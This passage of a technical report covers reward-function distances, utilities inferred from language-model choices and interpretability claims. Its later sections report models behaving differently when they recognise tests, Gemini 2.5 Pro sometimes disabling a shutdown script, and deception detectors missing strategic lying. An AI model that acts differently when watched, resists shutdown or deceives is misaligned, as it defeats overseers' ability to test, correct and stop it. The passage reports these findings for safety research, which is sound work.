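| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |

When the environments were about equally different, nearly all the benefit came from using more than one. Actively choosing the environments mattered when some were redundant. The version that skipped the first phase did at least as well as the full method, although the theorems don't cover that version.

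In a test with mazes, this version needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares are equally good. The experiments covered only small tasks in which the researchers could compute everything exactly, so they don't show how well the method works with large neural networks.

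### Distances between reward functions

To check a learned reward against a known one, researchers need a measure of distance that ignores differences that don't affect how policies rank. Comparing the rewards' values directly doesn't work, because multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly without changing any policy's rank. Direct comparison also misses important differences. Multiplying the same reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards with almost identical values that rank all policies in opposite orders.

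*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, which stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form that is the same for all rewards related by potential shaping. It then computes the correlation *ρ* between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of steps and converts it to a distance,

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

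Shifts and positive scaling don't change correlation, so they don't change the EPIC distance either. The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

EPIC samples the two states of a step independently, so many sampled steps may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate, and proposes an alternative that partly accounts for the environment's dynamics.

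*STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances that also ignore redistribution. Skalse and Abate give one way to compute the standard form. Pick any policy *π*, work out the value $V^\pi$ of each state under the reward in question, and set

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right].$$

In the route example, let *π* be the policy of going through B. Under the original reward, A is worth 4.5 and B is worth 5. The standard form is 0 for the step to B, 0 for finishing from B, and 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 for finishing directly. Under the shaped reward, A is still worth 4.5 and B is worth −5. The standard form is again 9 − 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 for the step to B, −5 + 5 = 0 for finishing from B, and −1.5 for finishing directly. A STARC distance divides each standard form by its size to remove the scale, then measures how far apart the results are.

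Skalse and Abate prove two guarantees. Suppose someone switches from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ because the second reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly. If $J_1$ is the expected return under the first reward, the loss satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1, R_2),$$

where *U* is a constant for the given environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance means that some such switch causes a large loss. Any other distance with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors, and is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike.

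The guarantees measure losses relative to the gap between the best and the worst policy. Suppose finishing directly from A yields 4.4 under one reward function and 4.6 under another, while going through B yields 4.5 under both. Going through B is then better under the first and worse under the second. The STARC distance between them is 1, the maximum for the version that Skalse and Abate use, although the agent can lose at most 0.1 by choosing wrongly. A developer who cares about absolute losses has to check the size of the gap too.

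STARC distances also apply to one environment at a time. The two tray rewards are at distance zero on the dry floor, even though one of them rewards breaking glasses. EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so it would generally give them a nonzero distance. EPIC therefore predicts behaviour on the dry floor poorly, but it is useful for detecting a difference that could matter if the floor might get wet.

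### When the model of the expert is wrong

All these results about behaviour assume that the learner knows how the expert's choices depend on the reward. Skalse and Abate study what happens when the learner's model of this dependence is wrong.

If a learner assumes that *β* is 1 and the expert's true *β* is 2, the inferred rewards are twice as large as they should be, but the ranking of policies doesn't change. For a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, an error in *β* is the only kind that always preserves the whole ranking. If this learner needs only the optimal policies, it can tolerate any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal expert cannot tolerate any other model of behaviour.

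Errors about the discount or the dynamics can be much worse. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all the standard models of behaviour, even a tiny error in either can lead to an inferred reward at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees between their standard forms. This matters in practice because psychologists have found that people don't discount the future at a constant rate, although the standard models assume they do.

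Small errors in the observed frequencies of actions can be just as damaging, because they can reverse the inferred reward. An expert who cares very little about the task acts almost at random, and so does an expert with equally weak but opposite preferences. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because a large shaping term can make a reward large while the part that affects behaviour remains tiny.

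These are worst cases, and some of them disappear if the true reward has a simple form. For example, if only a single kind of step earns a reward, no two candidate rewards differ by shaping, and the argument about the discount no longer applies. But the developer has to know that the true reward has this form, and the learning algorithm has to be limited to rewards of that form. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

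## Utilities inferred from a language model's choices

Researchers can infer values from a language model's choices much as they infer rewards from a human judge's choices. They ask the model many times which of two outcomes it prefers, then fit a number, called a *utility*, to each outcome. Some published results are alarming, such as the finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. How seriously to take such an exchange rate depends on how much of the utility scale the choices determine.

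### Fitting a utility to each outcome

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order. They used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, favouring those whose utilities seemed close.

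They assumed that each outcome's utility varies between answers according to a normal distribution, and that each outcome has its own mean and standard deviation. This is the Gaussian reward model with outcomes in place of responses, so the choices don't determine the zero or the unit of the utilities.

For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. More capable models generally gave better fits, and for the largest ones, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the means and standard deviations of the utilities from the models' activations. The probes did little better than chance on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but on larger models they were nearly as accurate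 as the fitted utilities.

These accuracy figures are evidence only about the order of the outcomes. A prediction counts as correct if the model usually chose the outcome with the higher mean, so applying any increasing function to the means would leave the accuracy at 92.0 percent. The probes' accuracy has the same limit, and it doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe extracts.

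The basic finding has held up in newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted 28 rankings across seven models and four subjects, which predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | What the evidence has to fix |
| --- | --- |
| The model prefers A to B | order |
| The model is indifferent between 10 units of X and 1 of Y | order |
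| The model maximises expected utility | utilities up to a positive affine map |
| The model values A twice as much as B | the same, and a natural zero |
| One model values A more than another model does | a unit and a zero that both models share |

Choices between gambles can reveal more about an agent's utilities than their order. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about *lotteries*, which give each outcome with a stated probability. The theorem places four conditions on an agent. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it finds some mixture of A and C as good as B. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them it prefers. An agent meets these conditions if and only if it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility under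 some utility function. That function is unique up to a positive affine map. For example, if C has utility 0 and A has utility 1, and the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a 70 percent chance of A with C otherwise, then B must have utility 0.7.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of $100, and compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its possible results. The difference shrank as models became more capable. This is evidence about the gaps between utilities, because an increasing transformation can make the two values differ. For example, if $0, the lottery and $100 have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the lottery's utility equals the average. Squaring the utilities gives 0, 0.25 and 1, so the lottery's utility is 0.25 but the average is still 0.5.

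A model could fail the test and still maximise expected utility. The fitted scale comes from the noise in the model's answers, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from its choices between gambles, so one scale could be an increasing function of the other rather than identical to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating consistency tests of this general kind as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

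Even if a model maximises expected utility perfectly, we can't infer from its choices that it values one outcome twice as much as another. Adding 10 to every utility turns 2 and 1 into 12 and 11 but changes none of the choices. Ratios are meaningful only if the scale has a natural zero, which would have to separate good outcomes from bad ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports such a point for the experiences that models say made them more or less happy. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that these data don't distinguish pleasure from preference or role-play. Whatever the zero measures, knowing only the zero and the order of the utilities lets us say which are positive or negative, but not what their ratios are. Cubing every utility preserves the order and the zero but turns 2 and 1 into 8 and 1.

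### Trade-off rates

Finding a rate of exchange between two goods from an observed point of indifference requires only the order of their utilities, not a ratio scale. GPT-4o always chose $10,000 over a car and the car over $1,000, but when it had to choose between $3,000 and the car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and averaging over both answer orders did improve the fit for many models. If this interpretation is right, $3,000 and the car have equal utilities, and any increasing map keeps them equal. Even if it is wrong, GPT-4o's preference still switches from the car to the money somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000 on every utility scale.

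The rates between human lives involve an extra step. For each good *X*, the researchers fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

to the utilities of different quantities *N*, then looked for quantities of two goods with equal utility. Suppose 10 units of X have a utility of 1 and 100 units have a utility of 2. A logarithmic curve and a straight line both pass through these points. The table shows how many units of X have the same utility as one unit of Y.

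| Utility of one Y | Logarithmic curve | Straight line | Any increasing curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 32 | 55 | between 10 and 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 190 | more than 100 |

Squaring every utility keeps the order and the indifference at 100. But in the last row, the utility of Y becomes 9, and refitting a logarithmic curve to the new utilities of X, 1 and 4, changes the rate from 1,000 to about 4,600.

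The real experiments are better than this example, because a logarithmic curve matched GPT-4o's utilities closely and the researchers dropped goods for which it fitted badly. The close fit supports rates within the range of quantities they asked about, but rates outside that range depend on extrapolating the curve. The paper's chart of rates between the wellbeing of different individuals has an axis from 0.00001 to 1,000, and a rate near either end would be an observation only if the questions covered quantities that far apart.

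A single exchange rate between X and Y also requires their utility curves to have the same slope against log₁₀ *N*. If *N* units of X have utility log₁₀ *N* and *N* units of Y have utility 1 + 2 log₁₀ *N*, one unit of Y is worth 10 of X, but ten units of Y are worth 1,000 of X, or 100 each.

The paper's experiment on patience offered models $1,000 now or various amounts later, and estimated from their choices the later amount at which each model switched. That amount doesn't depend on the utility scale, but using it to measure how much the model discounts future value assumes a scale on which utility is proportional to money.

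### Wording changes strength more easily than direction

GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several sets of option labels and small changes of phrasing. The exchange rates between groups can still change a lot, because on a logarithmic utility curve a difference in utility corresponds to a ratio of quantities. If the slopes stay the same, halving the utility gap between two groups changes an exchange rate of 100 to 1 into 10 to 1.

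The original question is also ambiguous. For example, it might offer a choice between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims from a terminal illness, without specifying what happens to the other group. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. When one reader re-ran the released code on GPT-4o and spelled out the deaths in each option, the exchange rate fell from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life, and from about 12 to 2 American lives per Nigerian life. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which applies a similar method to newer models, gives the original American-to-Nigerian figure as roughly 20. The re-run ranked the groups in the same order under both wordings, so the claim that GPT-4o ranks these groups unequally remained true even though the new wording removed most of the measured inequality.

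*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found a similar pattern in the advice models give. It presented the same probabilities to seven models in neutral terms, as gains, and as losses. The recommendation changed in 32 percent of 6,644 cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.6 percent. Nearly all the other changes were to or from "uncertain".

However, a change in wording can reverse which option a model prefers. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. Two of the six kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points between the wordings. Any gap above 50 points means the majority choice reversed. These models answered without reasoning first, and the paper cites evidence that reasoning models are much less sensitive to such wording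 changes.

### Whether there is a single order

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) challenges even the claim about order. The researchers had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four domains, including jokes and people whom a runaway car might hit. If a model followed a single ranking with equal noise on every item, and usually chose A over B and B over C, it would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models violated this condition significantly, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the answer order fixed.

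This result doesn't refute the model in *Utility Engineering*, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The Gaussian model predicts that A will be chosen over B 92 percent of the time, B over C 58 percent, and A over C only 65 percent. These probabilities violate the condition even though they all come from one ranking.

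A cycle of majority choices is harder to explain, because no set of means and standard deviations can produce one. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

They suggest that a model mixes several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. Such mixtures often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking. The effective number of rankings for the car dilemmas ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For a model like DeepSeek-R1 14B, "prefers A to B" describes an average, and a user who asks once may get an answer from a ranking that places B above A.

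### Comparing two models

Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities of more capable models are more alike, as measured by the cosine between two models' lists of utilities. A cosine depends on where the zero of each list is set. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for three outcomes have a cosine of 0.71 with utilities of 3, 2 and 1, although the preferences are opposite. If we shift each list to average zero, the cosine becomes −1. The cosine of the shifted lists is their correlation, which doesn't depend on either model's unit, so a claim that utilities converge in this sense doesn't need a common unit. The paper also measures how much the utilities of an outcome vary across similarly capable models, which does require a common unit.

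The claim that one model cares more about its own survival than another does requires a unit of utility that the two models share. Each model's choices don't determine the unit of its own utilities, so they can't determine a shared one. Using the noise in each model's choices as the unit makes a model that answers more consistently seem to care more about everything. Scaling both models' utilities to run from 0 to 1 assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes on the list matters equally to both.

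Money may not provide a common unit for a model's utilities. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that no single stable utility in dollars could reproduce models' average numerical judgements.

Points of indifference are easier to compare between models. If one model is indifferent between six units of X and one of Y, and another between two units of X and one of Y, both figures count units of X and neither depends on a utility scale. The models still have to understand the question in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to the news of a cure.

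### From a measured preference to a safety decision

To detect an unwanted preference, such as one for preserving a model's weights over saving a child, a developer only needs to know which option the model ranks higher. That ranking should persist when the wording and the order of the answers change. To measure the preference's strength, the developer can find the quantity at which the model switches its choice, or the probability at which it stops choosing a gamble, and report the exact question along with the number.

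None of this shows that the preference affects the model's work. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome that the model ranked highly beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect extra effort, since texts won 76.8 percent of the time when the model was explicitly told to do well.

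Other behaviour seems to follow preferences. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' values bias their answers to estimation questions when the answer decides which cause benefits from a bet. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) found that stated preferences correlated with choices in a virtual environment, more clearly in some models than in others. The null result on effort therefore doesn't justify ignoring an unwanted preference, but a developer has to test the preference's effects in the kind of task where they would matter.

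Training can remove a preference without using a utility scale, because it can target the choices themselves. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to match how often a simulated assembly of US citizens chose each outcome. On held-out questions, the model then agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6 percent of the time, up from 73.2 percent. Those questions paired outcomes from the same set of 373 used in training, so the model had almost certainly seen nearly all of the outcomes in other pairs. A separate test is needed to tell whether the new preferences also appear under different wording or in what the model does.

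## Four proposals for choosing the equivalence class

Researchers have proposed four ways to choose which transformations count as mere changes of description, since evidence alone doesn't settle the question. Yao and colleagues would base the choice on the claim and the network's architecture, and Joshi and colleagues on the experiments a researcher can run. Others would base it on the decision that depends on the claim, or would describe one trained model exactly as it is and claim nothing more general.

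### The largest group under which a claim survives

Yao and colleagues ask researchers to state the object they extract from the activations, the procedure that produces it, the claim they make about it, and the *group* of reversible transformations under which the claim should hold.

The procedure matters because two procedures can produce the same kind of object but remain valid under different transformations. Suppose activations have standard deviations of 3 and 2 along two uncorrelated coordinates. Principal component analysis picks the first axis as the main direction. If we halve the first coordinate, the standard deviations become 1.5 and 2, and the method picks the second axis. The difference between two average activations is also a direction, but halving the first coordinate of every activation also halves the first coordinate of the difference, which still describes the same contrast.

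Researchers can't choose the group of transformations freely. Some changes to a network's weights alter its activations but not its outputs. Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about the function a model computes must stay true under all such changes, and they call this minimum requirement the architectural floor.

The requirement rules out a lot in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's activation by one matrix to get a *query* and by another to get a *key*. The dot product of one token's query and another's key determines how much the first token draws on the second. If we multiply all queries by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and all keys by its inverse transpose, every dot product stays the same:

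$$(\Lambda q)^\top (\Lambda^{-\top} k) = q^\top k.$$

In this example, the change divides the second coordinate of the query by 3 and multiplies the second coordinate of each key by 3.

| | Original network | Rewritten network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Keys A, B and C | (1, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) | (1, 0), (2, 3), (1, 6) |
| Attention scores for A, B and C | 1, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 |
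| Cosine between A and B | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Cosine between B and C | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different cosines between their keys. This matters for KeyDiff, which saves memory on long texts by using these cosines to decide which stored keys to discard. A simple rule that discards one of the two most similar keys would discard A or B in the original network but B or C in the rewritten one.

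Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, a technique called RoPE. RoPE works on pairs of coordinates, and $\Lambda$ can then generally only rotate and scale each pair. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of adjustable numbers in $\Lambda$ from 16,384 to 128. But we can still scale different pairs by different factors, which changes the cosines.

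Yao and colleagues propose a measure that avoids the problem,

$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[(q^\top(k_1 - k_2))^2\right],$$

the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces another. With the single query in the table, the distance from A to B is 4 and the distance from B to C is 2, in both networks. Yao and colleagues don't test whether this measure would choose better keys to discard, and they don't dispute that KeyDiff works. Their objection is to using cosines between keys to explain what the network computes.

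Changing queries and keys in this way doesn't affect the activations that pass from one layer to the next, so it gives no reason to reject cosine similarities measured there. Researchers therefore have to say where in the network they took a measurement.

Yao and colleagues also audited common quantities to find the largest group that preserves each one. The table shows a selection.

| Quantity | Largest group that preserves it | What the quantity depends on |
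| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of dimensions the centred activations span | invertible affine maps | linear dependence |
| CCA | invertible affine maps | linear relations |
| Cosine between two directions | similarity transformations | angles |
| Linear CKA | similarity transformations | relative sizes of dot products |
| Nearest-neighbour agreement | similarity transformations | order of distances |
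| Size of a steering intervention | isometries | a fixed unit of length |
| Procrustes distance | isometries | a fixed unit of length |
| Sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder | reordering features and flipping their signs | individual feature axes |

The entry for Procrustes distance applies to the version without rescaling. The version described earlier first scales both sets of activations to the same size, so uniform stretches don't affect it either. An extra step can also make a method sensitive to more transformations. One variant of CCA first discards the directions with little variation. An invertible linear map can change which directions those are, so it can change this variant's result, even though it wouldn't change the result of CCA alone.

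Almost any claim stays true if the declared group of transformations is small enough, so Yao and colleagues ask for the largest group under which the claim stays true. They treat the size of this group as the strength of the claim. This makes it easy to see whether two papers make the same claim, but it is a poor guide to which claims are worth making. The claim that a layer contains the information stays true under every invertible map, but it is true of almost any layer, even in an untrained network. The claim that a linear probe can read the information stays true under fewer maps but is more informative.

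Joshi and colleagues make a related objection to Barbiero and colleagues, who define interpretability through symmetries. They argue that the definition doesn't explain how breaking a symmetry leads to a concrete failure. The same objection applies to the KeyDiff example, because a rule can depend on the choice of coordinates and still work well in a trained model's coordinates.

### The question, the interventions and what they leave open

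In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity that would answer their question (the *estimand*), the interventions that would measure it, and the equivalence class that the evidence leaves open.

They distinguish three kinds of question. For example, a researcher could ask whether a layer's activations predict refusals, whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, or whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that it answered. Activations can predict refusals without causing them, because an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both. Similarly, a change that raises the average refusal rate over many prompts may not change the model's response to a particular one.

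The equivalence class depends on what the researcher can do. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A researcher can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but can with a magnet. Similarly, separating sentiment from topic requires texts that vary one without the other, as with the sparse shift autoencoders.

Joshi and colleagues also suggest how precisely a representation must be known for each task. For classifying activations into two groups, they consider it enough to know the representation up to an affine map, which assumes that someone refits the classifier. For steering, it may be enough to find the set of dimensions that related concepts share, without separating the concepts within it. Editing a single fact requires separating the individual elements.

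The study examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how often they go beyond the evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the method supported. But the study inferred the strength of each claim partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely, so this doesn't mean that half the findings were wrong.

The best argument for this approach is that it identifies assumptions to check before deployment. For example, if a method can separate two concepts only when they vary independently in the data, a developer can check whether they do. The main weakness is that many of these assumptions are difficult to check in a language model, and nobody knows the true list of the model's concepts. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether their framework can predict failures.

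### Only as fine as the decision requires

A developer could instead start from a decision and ask only for what that decision requires. This report introduced that rule at the start with the three responses A, B and C, and researchers who study rewards have developed it furthest.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, defends a similar attitude. The company's interpretability team had largely given up on reverse-engineering whole networks, and now recommends choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable task that tracks progress towards the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

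Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that "partial understanding sufficed".

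The team needed to know what else its vector changed, though it didn't have to show that the vector was the only direction for test awareness. If subtracting the vector also makes the model more careless, some of the 8 percent may come from the intervention itself. The post recognises this as a core difficulty of such work. Even a practical question can therefore require some identification, though much less than a full account of the model's concepts would require.

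Some questions about a model's behaviour can be answered without any claim about its activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show what the model would do under stronger pressure.

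Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is evidence about other conditions only if it rules out explanations that predict success on the proxy and failure elsewhere. In an example from Google DeepMind, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. A detector that tracks the intention to deceive could get the same score. To tell the two apart, a developer needs cases where the model deceives without admitting it.

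The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Google DeepMind also recommends testing on different data and looking for ways the proxy could mislead. Both sides cite the finding that probes built on sparse autoencoders didn't generalise better to new data. Google DeepMind had expected that they would, and learned otherwise by testing them. Joshi and colleagues attribute the failure to training data that didn't determine which features would generalise, and say that identification theory makes it predictable. But the theory shows only that such a failure is possible, so the tests that established it happened are at least as important here.

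The main objection to choosing by use is that uses change. A reward learned on a dry floor can be adequate there but dangerous on a wet one, and a probe that ranks messages well can fail when someone uses it as an alarm. If a developer states only that a measurement was "good enough", the next user has to guess the intended use.

### Describing one trained model

A researcher can also describe the geometry of one trained network as it stands, including the angle between a probe and a steering vector. Yao and colleagues accept these descriptions as long as nobody extends them to other models without showing that they are stable across training runs.

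This approach suits many engineering tasks. A company deploys one set of weights, and its probes read the activations from those weights. If discarding keys by cosine works in that model, the company can keep doing it even if it would fail in a rewritten network that nobody runs. Some angles may also be similar across training runs, as the two copies of Pythia-160M suggested, even though no theorem about outputs requires it.

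The drawback is that the facts may not hold for the next version of the same model, which can then require new measurements. Light fine-tuning damaged frozen probes in roughly half of Duan's cases. Checking several training runs is also expensive for large models. Without that check, "truth and politeness are perpendicular in this model" may be correct, but it gives little reason to expect the same angle in another model.

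### Football numbers and forbidden calculations

Psychologists and statisticians have argued since the 1950s about whether a scale's type should determine which calculations are allowed. In 1951, Stevens applied his classification of scales to statistics, allowing medians for ordinal data but in principle reserving means for interval and ratio scales. Textbooks adopted the rule, and some statistical software later enforced it.

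Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, mocked the rule with a story about a professor who sells shirt numbers from a vending machine. The numbers only identify players, so they form a nominal scale. The first-year students complain that theirs are too low. A statistician finds that their 1,600 numbers average 50.3, while all the numbers loaded into the machine average 54.3 with a standard deviation of 16. The difference is

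$$\frac{54.3 - 50.3}{16} \times \sqrt{1600} = 10$$

standard errors, which has a probability below 1 percent for random draws from any distribution. The professor protests that nobody may add or multiply such numbers. "The numbers don't know that," the statistician answers.

The calculation answers a sensible question. But Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, pointed out that arithmetic on labels can also produce nonsense. If Bob Smyth wears number 2 and Joe Faguda wears number 6, it does not follow that three players like Smyth are equivalent to one like Faguda.

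Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, explain why both are right. The statistician's question is about the machine, not the players. Differences in how far the machine favours low numbers are meaningful, and they show that the average measures this property on an interval scale, so the test obeys Stevens's rule. They also report that Lord, in 1954, advised researchers to use methods based on order if they want a conclusion about an ordinal property that doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

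In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue that the type of a scale depends on the question being asked of the data. In their example, guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and number 126 won. One guest used the number as a label when she compared it with her own ticket, then as a count when she remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. A guest with ticket 56 used only the order when he concluded that he had arrived too early to win. Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply that this is not a problem for measurement theory, because the same numbers can represent several properties.

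Velleman and Wilkinson propose checking the type of scale after an analysis, when there is a conclusion to compare it with. Ruling out calculations in advance because of the scale type can prevent discoveries. For instance, the numbers on animal cages may look like labels, but if they correlate with an experiment's results, the position of the cages may have affected the animals.

They also cite the statistician John Tukey's warning against treating a slightly inaccurate interval scale as if it recorded only order. The warning applies to reward models. Two assumptions about judges' noise gave ratios of 4 and 3.4 for the same pair of gaps, so one gap is several times larger than the other under either assumption. A developer who discarded the gaps because the evidence doesn't fix their exact ratio would lose that useful information.

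So the type of scale should limit what people conclude from a calculation, without forbidding the calculation. Yao and colleagues' proposal is compatible with this, since they don't object to computing cosines between keys. If those cosines turned out to be the same in every training run, that would be worth explaining, and researchers would have to compute them to find out.

### Where the verdicts differ

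Under all four proposals, researchers can't infer "the model uses this direction when it deceives" from "a probe can read deception here". They may still report any measurement, provided the conclusion doesn't go beyond it. The proposals differ in what else a claim needs, as the table shows for three examples.

| Approach | "These two keys are similar because their cosine is 0.9" | "Adding this vector makes the model refuse" | "A linear probe detects deception in this layer" |
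| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest group | not a fact about the function computed | holds under affine maps if the vector changes with the activations | holds under affine maps if the probe can be rewritten |
| Estimand and interventions | requires a test of what happens when one key replaces the other | holds for the tested prompts, without showing how the model normally refuses | shows that deception is decodable, not that the model uses the information |
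| Choice by use | acceptable if discarding one of them does little harm | enough for a developer whose tests cover the expected prompts and side effects | enough for ranking, but an alarm also needs a tested threshold |
| One trained model | true of these weights | true of these weights at this strength | true of these weights, and needs a new test after an update |

The proposals disagree most about the keys. Suppose two networks give identical outputs, but discarding keys by cosine similarity works well in one and badly in the other. A developer who chooses by use would adopt the method in the first network and reject it in the second. Someone describing each trained model would report a different fact about similarity for each. Yao and colleagues would say that neither fact is a property of the function the networks share. Joshi and colleagues would ask for an experiment that replaces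 one key with another, which would give the same result in both networks if it swapped corresponding keys.
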